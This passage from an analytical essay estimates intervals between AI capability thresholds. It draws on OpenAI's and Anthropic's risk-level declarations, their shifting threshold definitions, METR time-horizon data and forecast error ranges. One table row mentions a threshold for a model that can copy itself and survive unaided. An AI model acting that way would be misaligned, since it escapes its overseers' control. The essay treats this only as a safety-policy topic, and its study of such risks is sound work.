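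OpenAI's two highest cybersecurity levels, High and Critical, have enough dates for a calculation. OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below High on 19 November 2025 and treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on 5 February 2026. The window for High is therefore 78 days, or a little less, because GPT-5.2-Codex also fell short in between. The window for Critical is 54 days. It runs from 9 July 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had assessed as High rather than Critical, to the declaration about Astra on 1 September.

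| Interval from High to Critical | From | To | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 5 February 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 154 | 5.1 |
| As declared | 5 February 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 208 | 6.8 |
| Longest | 19 November 2025 | 1 September 2026 | 286 | 9.4 |

If each threshold was equally likely to be crossed on any day of its window, the best estimate of the gap is the midpoint, 220 days, with a typical error of about four weeks. On average, a declaration lags the crossing by half its window, which is 39 days for High and 27 for Critical. Subtracting one declaration date from the other cancels most of this lag, so the declared gap differs from the estimate by only 12 days.

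The bounds assume that OpenAI had no better model than the ones it tested, which is doubtful. It was testing Astra within a month of releasing Sol, so a version of Astra that met the Critical definition may already have existed on 9 July. In that case the true interval could be shorter than 154 days. Companies also keep some models internal. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), discusses one that Anthropic does not plan to release. That model correctly diagnosed 62.8% of a set of past technical problems at Anthropic, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

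Testing more often would narrow the windows, but in October 2024 Anthropic began allowing up to six months of improvements between full rounds of tests, instead of three. It had found that the shorter schedule made its teams test less thoroughly. The trade seems fair, because a narrow window is useless if the test that marks its start was wrong.

A finding that a danger has not yet arrived can also rest on weak evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed the argument in May and concluded that it did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey, counted one missing answer as negative, and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

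METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report alone. It agreed with Anthropic because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Anthropic was probably right in February, but a reader of its report could not have established that at the time.

### Precautionary designations

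A company makes a precautionary designation when it applies a level's safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has reached that level, as Anthropic did with ASL-3. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began preparing the safeguards while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still did not need them. It then released Opus 4 with the safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them, and kept open the option of removing them.

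More than nine months later, Karnofsky (2026), who had led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Yet a passage dated two days earlier in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, its public list of safety goals, describes its most powerful models as able to help people with basic technical training make such weapons.

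On the strictest reading, a model could have first crossed the ASL-3 threshold at any time between the release of Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 and 1 September 2026, when Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached the similar CB-1 threshold. The gap between ASL-2 and ASL-3, measured as 20 months from the declarations, could then be anywhere from 17 to 35 months.

When a company declares a risk level as a precaution, it does so earlier than it otherwise would, which shortens the gap before that level and lengthens the gap after it. Anthropic's 20-month gap before ASL-3 is therefore more likely to be too short than too long, and any gap measured from ASL-3 to a higher level is likely to be too long. If a company is equally cautious in declaring the levels at the start and end of a gap, the two errors cancel.

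OpenAI was more cautious at the start of its 208-day gap than at the end. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence, in keeping with the precautionary approach in its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, but by 1 September it believed that Astra met the Critical definition. The September date is better evidence that a threshold was crossed, but there is no start date based on the same standard. The 183-day gap ending on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out Critical, is a better measure of pace because both of its dates are precautionary.

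The cost of safeguards can delay a declaration. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that higher thresholds had been reached, since doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Karnofsky describes "distortive pressures" on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic's leaders thought AI had a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers by then without a pause in development or a comparable slowdown.

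Anthropic found ASL-3 less burdensome by comparison. A company in this position is likely to declare the less burdensome lower level early and the more burdensome upper level late, and both tendencies lengthen the declared gap. But OpenAI declared Astra Critical within 25 days of raising the possibility, even though the stronger safeguards had already delayed parts of the model's development and release.

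### Definitions that changed between declarations

Anthropic has changed its thresholds, or its plans for defining them, at least six times since 2023. The table lists the main changes and the company's reasons for them.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can copy itself and survive unaided gets more tests instead of automatically needing stricter safeguards | At the level first set, this ability did not require ASL-3 |
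| March 2025 | Anthropic no longer promises to define each level's tests before reaching the level below | Thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" |
| February 2026 | One AI R&D threshold replaces two, and the policy no longer sets out future ASLs | Fixed lists of future safeguards are too rigid |
| April 2026 | AI must double the rate of overall progress, not the productivity of researchers | Readers could take the old wording either way |
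| May 2026 | For new biological and chemical weapons, AI must be able to replace scarce experts, not just give significant help | The new wording fits the danger better |
| July 2026 | Progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI | A steady pace may simply continue instead of accelerating |

The March 2025 change drew criticism because Anthropic activated ASL-3 only 52 days later, and in 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete accused the company of backing away from this promise without saying so in its main list of policy changes, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that its board had to approve changes, and that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4.

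Obsolete accepted the last point but objected that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the threshold. This objection matters most for measuring an interval, because without agreed tests, the crossing of a threshold can be dated only by whatever standard the company adopts later.

Version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, avoided the problem by dropping the future levels, so the interval from ASL-3 to ASL-4 may never have an end date. Anthropic argued that some safeguards made sense only if competitors adopted them too, and that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Williams and Freund first objected, mainly because Anthropic had also dropped its implied commitment to pause. They came to think it was better for Anthropic to admit its constraints than to leave commitments in the policy that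 it would not follow.

The same version abolished the lower AI R&D threshold, for automating entry-level research, when Anthropic's models were getting close to it. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged that Opus 4.6 did not cross that threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective.

Later rewordings changed what would count as crossing the remaining threshold. Suppose the best models would gain 7.5 points a year on a capability index without AI's help (an invented figure) but actually gain 15, the same as in earlier years. Anthropic's April wording counts this as a doubling because it compares progress only with what would have happened without AI. Under the July wording, models would have to gain 30 points a year, double the earlier rate. The change was sensible, because Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, but it could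 delay a declaration by months or years without any change in AI.

If the wording of a threshold changes between two declarations, the gap between them reflects both the edit and AI progress, and the dates alone cannot separate the two. Sometimes it is unclear whether the edit lengthened or shortened the gap. The May 2026 rewording, for example, called for more ability from the AI but lowered the required harm from "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse.

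Mowshowitz expects companies to adjust a threshold, or find some way around it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically falls short. If he is right, the declaration dates reflect each company's general sense of danger more than its published definitions.

Of the four finished gaps at Anthropic and OpenAI, only OpenAI's cybersecurity gap from High to Critical began and ended under the same version of the company's framework, the one from 2025. Anthropic's gap from ASL-2 to ASL-3 spans the changes it made in October 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI's two gaps from Medium to High span its April 2025 revision, which abolished the Medium rating. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the 2025 framework too, so its next gap may also span a revision.

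### Unequal steps between levels

OpenAI defines its risk levels by what a model can do, so High need not lie halfway between Medium and Critical. The time between levels depends on both the distance between them and the speed of progress. In cybersecurity, going from Medium to High took 345 days, and going from High to Critical took 208. This could mean that the distances were equal and progress became 1.7 times as fast, or that the speed was constant and the second distance was 40% shorter. If the speed doubled, the second distance was 20% longer than the first.

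An independent measure of progress could show whether the second gap was shorter because AI accelerated or because the levels were closer together. The top score on Epoch AI's public index rose by about 15 points a year throughout, so it rose about 14 points during the first gap and 8.5 during the second. By that measure, the second pair of levels was closer together and AI did not accelerate. But the index covers general ability, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, so its models' hacking ability may have started improving faster without the index showing it. The shorter second gap is therefore weak evidence of acceleration.

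### Predicting the next gap from the last one

Even with perfect dates and fixed definitions, one gap is very little data. Suppose that declarations arrive at random at a constant rate λ, so that the chance of one next month is the same however long the wait has been. If the last gap was *x*, the chance that the next exceeds *r* times *x* is e^(−λrx). The last gap was itself random, with probability density λe^(−λx), so the overall chance comes from averaging over every possible *x*:

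P(next gap > r × last gap) = ∫₀^∞ λe^(−λx) · e^(−λrx) dx = 1 / (1 + r)

The rate cancels out, so the forecaster does not need to know it. Setting *r* to 9 gives a 10% chance that the next gap is more than nine times the last. Setting *r* to one ninth gives a 90% chance that the next gap is more than one ninth of the last, which leaves a 10% chance that it is shorter. The next gap therefore has an 80% chance of falling between one ninth of the last gap and nine times it. After Anthropic's 20-month gap, that range is about 2 to 180 months.

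The drop from 345 to 208 days in cybersecurity is weak evidence that the rate is increasing. By the same formula, a constant rate would produce a proportionally equal or larger drop in the next gap 38% of the time.

Assuming purely random arrival is too pessimistic, because AI makes progress during the wait. If each level instead requires four advances in a row, each arriving at random at the same constant rate, long and short waits partly offset each other. The 80% range then narrows to between 0.39 and 2.6 times the last gap, or 8 to 52 months if that gap was 20 months. This range is more useful, but the number four is invented, and unequal steps would widen the range again.

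Pooling more gaps improves the estimate if the calculation includes unfinished ones. OpenAI's three finished gaps total 861 days, and its unfinished gaps in biology and autonomy add at least 783 days without a declaration. Together, that is three declarations in 1,644 days, or one every 548 days, almost twice the 287-day average of the finished gaps. Under the constant-rate model, the 80% range for a new gap is roughly two months to five years. Pooling also assumes that every step is the same size, which is hard to believe given the biology and cybersecurity records.

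The record is more useful for ruling out complacent assumptions than for forecasting. OpenAI went from treating a model as High in cybersecurity to declaring one Critical in under seven months, so a safeguard that takes a year to build would have been late if work on it had begun when the model was treated as High. The declared dates are the right ones to use here because, under OpenAI's framework, stricter safeguards take effect when the company itself finds that a model has reached a level.

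## Whether intervals measured on tests hold for real work

Capability thresholds concern what AI can do in the world, but doubling times come mostly from tasks that a computer can score, and AI tends to do worse on real work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an early case in which AI agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked but could not easily be used as it stood, because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality.

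A shortfall like this makes dates wrong, but it changes the interval between two dates only if it grows or shrinks.

### A constant lag and slower growth

Suppose AI's time horizon on tests is 16 hours today and doubles every 3.6 months, which is METR's latest figure for the doubling time. The table compares this running example with two invented cases for real work, where the horizon is now a tenth as long.

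| | Reaches 16 hours | Reaches 167 hours | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Now | 12 months | 12 months |
| Real work, always a tenth of the test horizon | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Real work, doubling every 7.2 months | 24 months | 48 months | 24 months |

If the horizon on real work trails the test horizon by a constant lag, the window between thresholds stays the same length. If the real horizon instead grows more slowly, the window is twice as long, and the test horizon is a hundred times the real one by the time the window opens.

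How fast the gap grows therefore matters more than its size. AI's time horizon on tests doubles 3.3 times a year. If the ratio between the test horizon and the real-work horizon doubles once a year, the real-work horizon doubles only 2.3 times a year, and the window lasts just over 17 months.

METR's researchers have argued for something close to a constant lag since the first version of their time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The paper argues that the trend would still matter if the measured horizons were off by a factor of ten. At the seven-month doubling time it reports, an error of that size moves each date by just under two years.

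METR also checked whether AI improves more slowly on tasks that resemble real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how METR rated its tasks on 16 "messiness factors", features of real work that benchmarks tend to lack. AI did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar speed. This is decent evidence for a constant lag between tests and real work up to early 2025, though even METR's messier tasks were tidy enough to go into a benchmark.

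The case for slower growth is mostly about recent progress, because reinforcement learning may have sped up progress on tests more than on other work. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and suggested that recent training had not focused on problems in that format. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speed-up. If progress on real work never sped up, its doubling time is still about seven months, close to the last row of the table.

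### OpenAI's data on delegated research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) provides some of the best evidence on real work. The evidence comes from tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated to AI agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished these tasks without anyone stepping in.

| Time a human would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
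|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures give a rough estimate of the doubling time. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints) and fit METR's curve to each month's figures, the 50% horizon is 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is 1.4 doublings in seven months, or one every five months. At that rate, going from 16-hour to 167-hour tasks would take 17 months.

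Estimates from four percentages are imprecise, however. The fitted curve is flatter in October than in March. Using the average steepness for both months instead gives a doubling time of about three and a half months and a window of just under 12 months. At 50% success, OpenAI's data are therefore compatible with either a constant lag or moderately slower growth.

A more serious problem is that the researchers changed what they delegated, and success varies widely by type of task. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If a team delegated only the coding in March, and run-checking made up two-fifths of its delegated tasks by October, its success rate would rise from 25% to 47% with no improvement in the AI.

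That is an extreme case, but The Rundown AI reports that the use of agents to monitor and troubleshoot research runs had already grown by September. The bias could also run the other way. If researchers give agents harder work as they come to trust them, the success rates understate the improvement. The figures also exclude the tasks that researchers kept for themselves, and agents would probably do worse on those.

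Grading adds further uncertainty. OpenAI's earlier results, published on 6 September and also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of the charts. If the November figures leave them out too, and a fifth of tasks were uncertain (an invented share), the true October rate for 2-to-4-hour tasks could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

Results also depend on whether needing human help counts as failure. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. The thresholds for AI that works alone and AI that works with occasional help could therefore be far apart, even on the same tasks. OpenAI cautioned in the September post that overall research progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of agent success.

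### Naam's comparison of tests with internal work

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, argues that growth is much slower on real work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR-style horizons at 80% success, then divides these by horizons estimated from internal company data in OpenAI's November post and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam also makes the comparison with the *AI 2027* scenario.

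| Source of the longer horizon | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of the matching models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* | 111 | 114 |
| ECI frontier on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The internal horizons are very short. Faisal gives Naam's figures as nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI.

The last row of the table overstates the gap. It uses an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam reconstructed from index scores, but METR's own tests suggest a shorter one. Astra was released two days after Naam's comparison date. If its 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, its 80% horizon is between 7 and 10 hours.

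The 33-fold gap is a fairer comparison because it uses the same model on both sides, but the difference between tests and real work may not explain all of it. If METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, as argued in the critique described earlier, and Naam's conversion carries over the error, the gap for OpenAI shrinks to about threefold. The human times may also differ because METR's testers were new to each project, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might count as longer on METR's scale.

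Naam also claims that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark-based forecasts did. Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. But at the rate measured on METR's tests, one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would have grown only 2.2-fold in four months. If the internal horizon also grew, as Naam says, the gap could have tripled only if the forecast rose faster than METR's measured trend, so some of the widening comes from the forecast.

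The choice of 80% success matters even more. The rough fit to OpenAI's four percentages gives an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, and the October figure matches Naam's adjusted one. This implies a doubling time of 19 months, which would stretch the window to more than five years. The same fit gave a doubling time of 17 months at 50% success.

The two answers differ because agents improved more on the longer tasks. This flattened the fitted curve and made AI look less reliable on tasks of a few minutes, as can also happen with METR's own 80% horizons. Success rates measured on short tasks would be better evidence of reliability on those tasks than a curve fitted to longer ones.

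Naam responds to three criticisms in an addendum, including that ECI might not be the ideal measure. The reconstructed 26.7 hours lends some support to this criticism, since converting a general index into a task length adds an error that measuring the horizon directly would avoid.

Anthropic may also be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Its Claude Fable 5 had the highest public ECI score at the start of September, so the ratios of 133 and 177 probably partly reflect Anthropic's lead. The ratios of 33 and 41 don't have this problem. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, which makes it hard to tell whether Anthropic's models have a smaller gap between tests and real work.

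The remaining criticism is that some delegated tasks are impossible, and it is the most damaging to the claim of slow growth. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as making a bad idea work, whereas benchmark designers try to remove impossible tasks. If, hypothetically, 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to score 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, it can't score above 80%.

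If 15% of the tasks in OpenAI's figures were impossible, removing them and refitting the curve would give an 80% horizon of 17 minutes in March and 34 minutes in October. The doubling time would fall from 19 months to about seven. A fairly small share of impossible tasks could therefore account for much of the apparent slowness, although seven months is still about twice METR's 3.6 months.

Naam is right that tests overstate the length of tasks AI can reliably finish inside a company. The evidence that the gap is widening is much weaker, because it depends on the 80% horizon, which can be estimated only imprecisely from the available success rates. For the running example, 12 to 17 months is a reasonable estimate from OpenAI's data at 50% success. Someone who needs 80% reliability should allow for a much longer window.

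### Tasks that require judgment

Research also involves deciding what to work on, and an AI can do this badly even if it excels at well-specified tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

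METR has since used more tasks of this sort. Its September tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 included Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report (METR, 2026). That month it also tested Claude Opus 5.5 on Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which is based on a dataset of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026).

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included two judgment-heavy tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own work, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and the models were worse than humans at scoring the arguments.

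The press accounts are hard to reconcile with METR's own rating of the designs. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Yet according to the summary at the top of Faisal's article, no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, and the article then quotes METR's rating for Opus 5.5. Both can be true of evaluation design only if a design can clear the bar and still not be worth running.

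Whether AI has crossed the threshold depends on which threshold is meant. Opus 5.5 may have narrowly met METR's bar by September 2026, but no model had produced a design that METR would actually use by November. The interval between the two levels would therefore be at least two months.

The movement from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in about a year shows that AI is improving at this kind of judgment, but not how fast. The ratings rank designs without measuring the gaps between them, so nobody can count doublings or compare the improvement with the 3.3 doublings a year on METR's time-horizon tasks. METR's claims about its newest results are narrow for the same reason. It called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", based mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic.

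More data on hard-to-verify work may not come soon. Faisal notes that METR has few judgment tasks, and Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. Until the data improve, a test-based interval is safer to use for a threshold such as Automated Coder, where much of the work can be checked, than for Superhuman AI Researcher, which requires AI to choose research directions as well as carry them out.

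## Putting an error range on an estimated interval

Even when tests suit a threshold well, an estimate such as "12 months" needs a range that covers errors in both the distance between the thresholds and the speed of progress. Errors in measuring AI's time horizon can affect either one.

### The error on a single horizon

In March 2026, METR revised its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon to about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the 95% range as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, so METR's uncertainty about one existing model was wider than the running example's whole window, which runs from 16-hour to 167-hour tasks and spans 3.4 doublings.

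METR calculates an error range for an AI's time horizon by randomly resampling its tasks and the AI's attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. The range shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. For Opus 4.6, the range extends further above the estimate than below it because the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there was little evidence to rule out a high figure.

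Adding long tasks narrows the error range, but only temporarily. In January, METR increased its tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which cut the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an upper limit of 5.5 times the central estimate.

These ranges don't include the uncertainty from choices made in the analysis. METR tried several alternatives in March 2026, and most lowered the figure for Opus 4.6.

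| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Fit other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 25–40% lower |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |

METR also tried replacing the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. This lowered the estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's scores had improved. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Most of these alternatives give estimates within the 95% range, but nearly all are below 12 hours, so 12 hours is more likely to be too high than too low.

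### Which errors cancel

An interval depends on the ratio between two horizons, so an error that multiplies both by the same factor does not change it. For example, METR estimates that using ordinary averages of human times instead of geometric means would increase estimated task lengths by about 25%. If the increase is the same for short and long tasks, the interval stays the same.

Counting people's failed attempts is almost as harmless. ErnestScribbler found that counting them raises horizons by 28% to 47%, depending on the model. Most of that increase is common to all the models, and the difference between 28% and 47% is only 0.2 doublings, or about three weeks at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

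Errors that grow with task length don't cancel, and they most likely come from the human times for long tasks. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite and estimated the other 26. For tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. If the 26 errors were independent, they would mostly average out, and the estimates as a group would probably be within about 30% of the right length.

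A bias shared by all the estimates would not average out, and METR has reason to expect one. When estimates of task length are noisy, the longest ones tend to be too long. This inflates the horizons of the newest models, which are the ones that solve long tasks, and makes the trend look too steep.

Suppose the human times are right for one-hour tasks but double the true time for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. Progress from one-hour to 16-hour tasks then appears to be four doublings but is only three. Correcting for this raises a measured doubling time of 3.6 months to 4.8 months, and the window in the running example from 12 months to 16.

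The same bias would hardly affect the long-run trend. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings, so losing one doubling changes the doubling time by only about 8%. The bias would affect the recent trend more, because that trend covers fewer doublings. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a bias in the long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much AI accelerated in 2025.

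Some doublings of task length may also add more difficulty than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and they see no reason to assume that tasks longer than 30 hours will follow a straight line. That flat stretch covers 3.9 doublings, more than the running example's window. If a similar stretch began at 16 hours, AI could cross the window almost at once, while a steep stretch would delay it.

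### Combining distance and speed

In the next example, the lower threshold stays at 16 hours but the upper one is uncertain, because companies describe thresholds in words. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that the upper threshold is between 2 and 7 doublings away, a 10% chance that it is nearer, and a 10% chance that it is further.

Two doublings put the upper threshold at 64 hours. It could be that low because, as Cotra points out, people usually split long projects into pieces. An AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some AIs managing others. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. Seven doublings put the threshold at about a working year, which is Kokotajlo's estimate for Automated Coder.

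The forecaster uses an 80% range of 2.9 to 6.5 months for the doubling time. The two ends of the range are METR's January figures for the trend since 2024 and for the whole record.

The interval is the distance multiplied by the doubling time. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes the errors easy to combine:

1. Find the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of the two ends multiplied together. The middle distance is √(2 × 7) = 3.74 doublings, and the middle doubling time is √(2.9 × 6.5) = 4.34 months.
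2. Multiply the middles to get the median interval, 3.74 × 4.34 = 16.2 months.
3. Divide the top of each range by its middle. This gives a factor of 1.87 for the distance and 1.50 for the doubling time. Their natural logarithms are 0.626 and 0.404.
4. Square the two logarithms, add them and take the square root: √(0.392 + 0.163) = 0.745.
5. Convert back to a factor, e^0.745 = 2.11. Dividing and multiplying the median by 2.11 gives an 80% range of about 8 to 34 months.

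The distance accounts for 0.392 of the total of 0.555, or 71% of the variance. Knowing the doubling time exactly would still leave a range of 9 to 30 months, while knowing the distance exactly would leave a range of 11 to 24 months. Under these assumptions, defining the upper threshold more precisely would narrow the range more than measuring the trend better.

The median is longer than the earlier 12-month estimate for the running example, mostly because a doubling time of 4.34 months is longer than METR's latest figure. A forecaster who trusted the latest figure could centre the doubling time on 3.6 months and keep the same factor of error. The range would then be about 6 to 28 months, with a median of 13.5 months.

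For planning, the chance of a short interval may be more useful than the range. If the logarithms of both quantities follow a bell curve, there is a 30% chance that the interval is under 12 months and a 25% chance that it is over 24. A safeguard that takes a year to build would therefore have a 30% chance of being late if work began at the lower threshold. The average interval is 19 months, longer than the median, because a few very long intervals raise it. A plan that needed the full 19 months would run out of time in about 61% of cases.

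Adding the squares in step 4 assumes that the two errors are independent, meaning that learning the true distance would not change the forecaster's estimate of the speed. Distance and speed are therefore unlikely to both be at the extreme ends of their ranges. Multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together gives a range of 6 to 46 months, which is a 92% range if the errors are independent.

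Assuming the errors are independent is convenient but may be wrong. Someone who thinks tests overstate AI's abilities might put the upper threshold at a longer task length and also expect slower progress on real work. Both errors would then lengthen the interval. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 (0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together), the range widens to 7 to 40 months.

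The errors could also offset each other. If METR's times for long tasks are too high, measured horizons rise too quickly, but they also have to rise further before AI reaches a given level of real ability. If the correlation between the errors is −0.5, the range narrows to 9 to 28 months.

### Steady, speeding up or slowing down

The calculation also assumes that each doubling takes as long as the last. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four differently shaped curves to METR's January data. The curves fit that data about equally well but gave very different estimates of the time between reaching a one-month horizon and reaching a 125-year horizon.

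| Shape of growth | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | September 2028 | July 2032 | 46 months |
| Speeding up (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 | 29 months |
| Speeding up (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 | 25 months |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never | None |

That interval is more than ten doublings long, so small differences in shape add up. They matter less over fewer doublings. The next table repeats the worked example with each doubling 10% faster or slower than the last.

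| Each doubling compared with the last | Median interval | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 14 months | 7 to 26 months |
| Same time | 16 months | 8 to 34 months |
| 10% more time | 19 months | 8 to 45 months |

A forecaster who thinks the three cases are equally likely would get a combined range of about 8 to 35 months, hardly wider than the range for steady growth alone. The shape of growth mostly affects the upper end of the range, where the distance between thresholds is long.

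A sudden change in the pace of progress could matter more. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, argues that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It also argues that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 as the boost from reinforcement learning faded.

Tenfold growth a year is one doubling every 3.6 months. METR was still reporting that rate in November, so the slowdown had not shown up by then. If growth fell to threefold a year after half the doublings in the running example's window, the window would last 19 months instead of 12.

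Forecasters who share a model can publish very different ranges, partly because they disagree about shape. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each gave an 80% confidence range for when Automated Coder would arrive, assuming companies go as fast as they can.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2050 |
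| Lifland | June 2027 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' early dates are within five months of each other, while their late dates are up to 40 years apart. People who need to know how soon they must be ready can therefore get a fairly consistent answer.

### Forecasts against outcomes

A calculated range covers only the errors the forecaster thought to include. Comparing past forecasts with what happened gives some idea of how much error it leaves out.

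On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40. The best model METR had measured was Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Continuing the long-run trend would have given a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this to 24 because recent growth might have been faster.

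METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February and lowered it to about 12 hours on 3 March. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that the January forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative" and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

So far the outcome is between the two forecasts. METR's November figure for Astra, about a working week according to Faisal, is at the top of Cotra's January range but less than half of the March guess. But Astra came out in early September, and another four months at METR's latest rate would bring the horizon to about 85 hours by the end of December. The January range would then be clearly too low and the March guess only somewhat too high.

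Cotra's range was narrow even given what was known in January. Cotra gave the horizon a 60% chance of ending up between 15 and 40 hours, a range of 1.4 doublings. METR's published 95% range for Opus 4.5 at the time ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which is about 1.5 doublings when scaled down to 60% confidence. Cotra's range for the horizon after a year of progress was therefore slightly narrower than METR's range for the model at the start. Some of the measurement error would have cancelled if METR had kept the same tasks, but it needed new ones to measure longer horizons.

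The *AI 2027* scenario erred in the other direction. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened and concluded in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a 12-month interval in the scenario would take over 18 months. In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the figure to 70–90%, which implies 13 to 17 months.

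Even in hindsight, the pace depends on how the forecasters average the results. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66% in February, but averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or 84%, depending on whether they used the mean or the median. Individual measures varied much more:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
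- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- Time horizons at 80% success grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace. The higher figure uses a central forecast from the model behind the scenario. The lower one uses the curve that the forecasters originally published, which contained an error.

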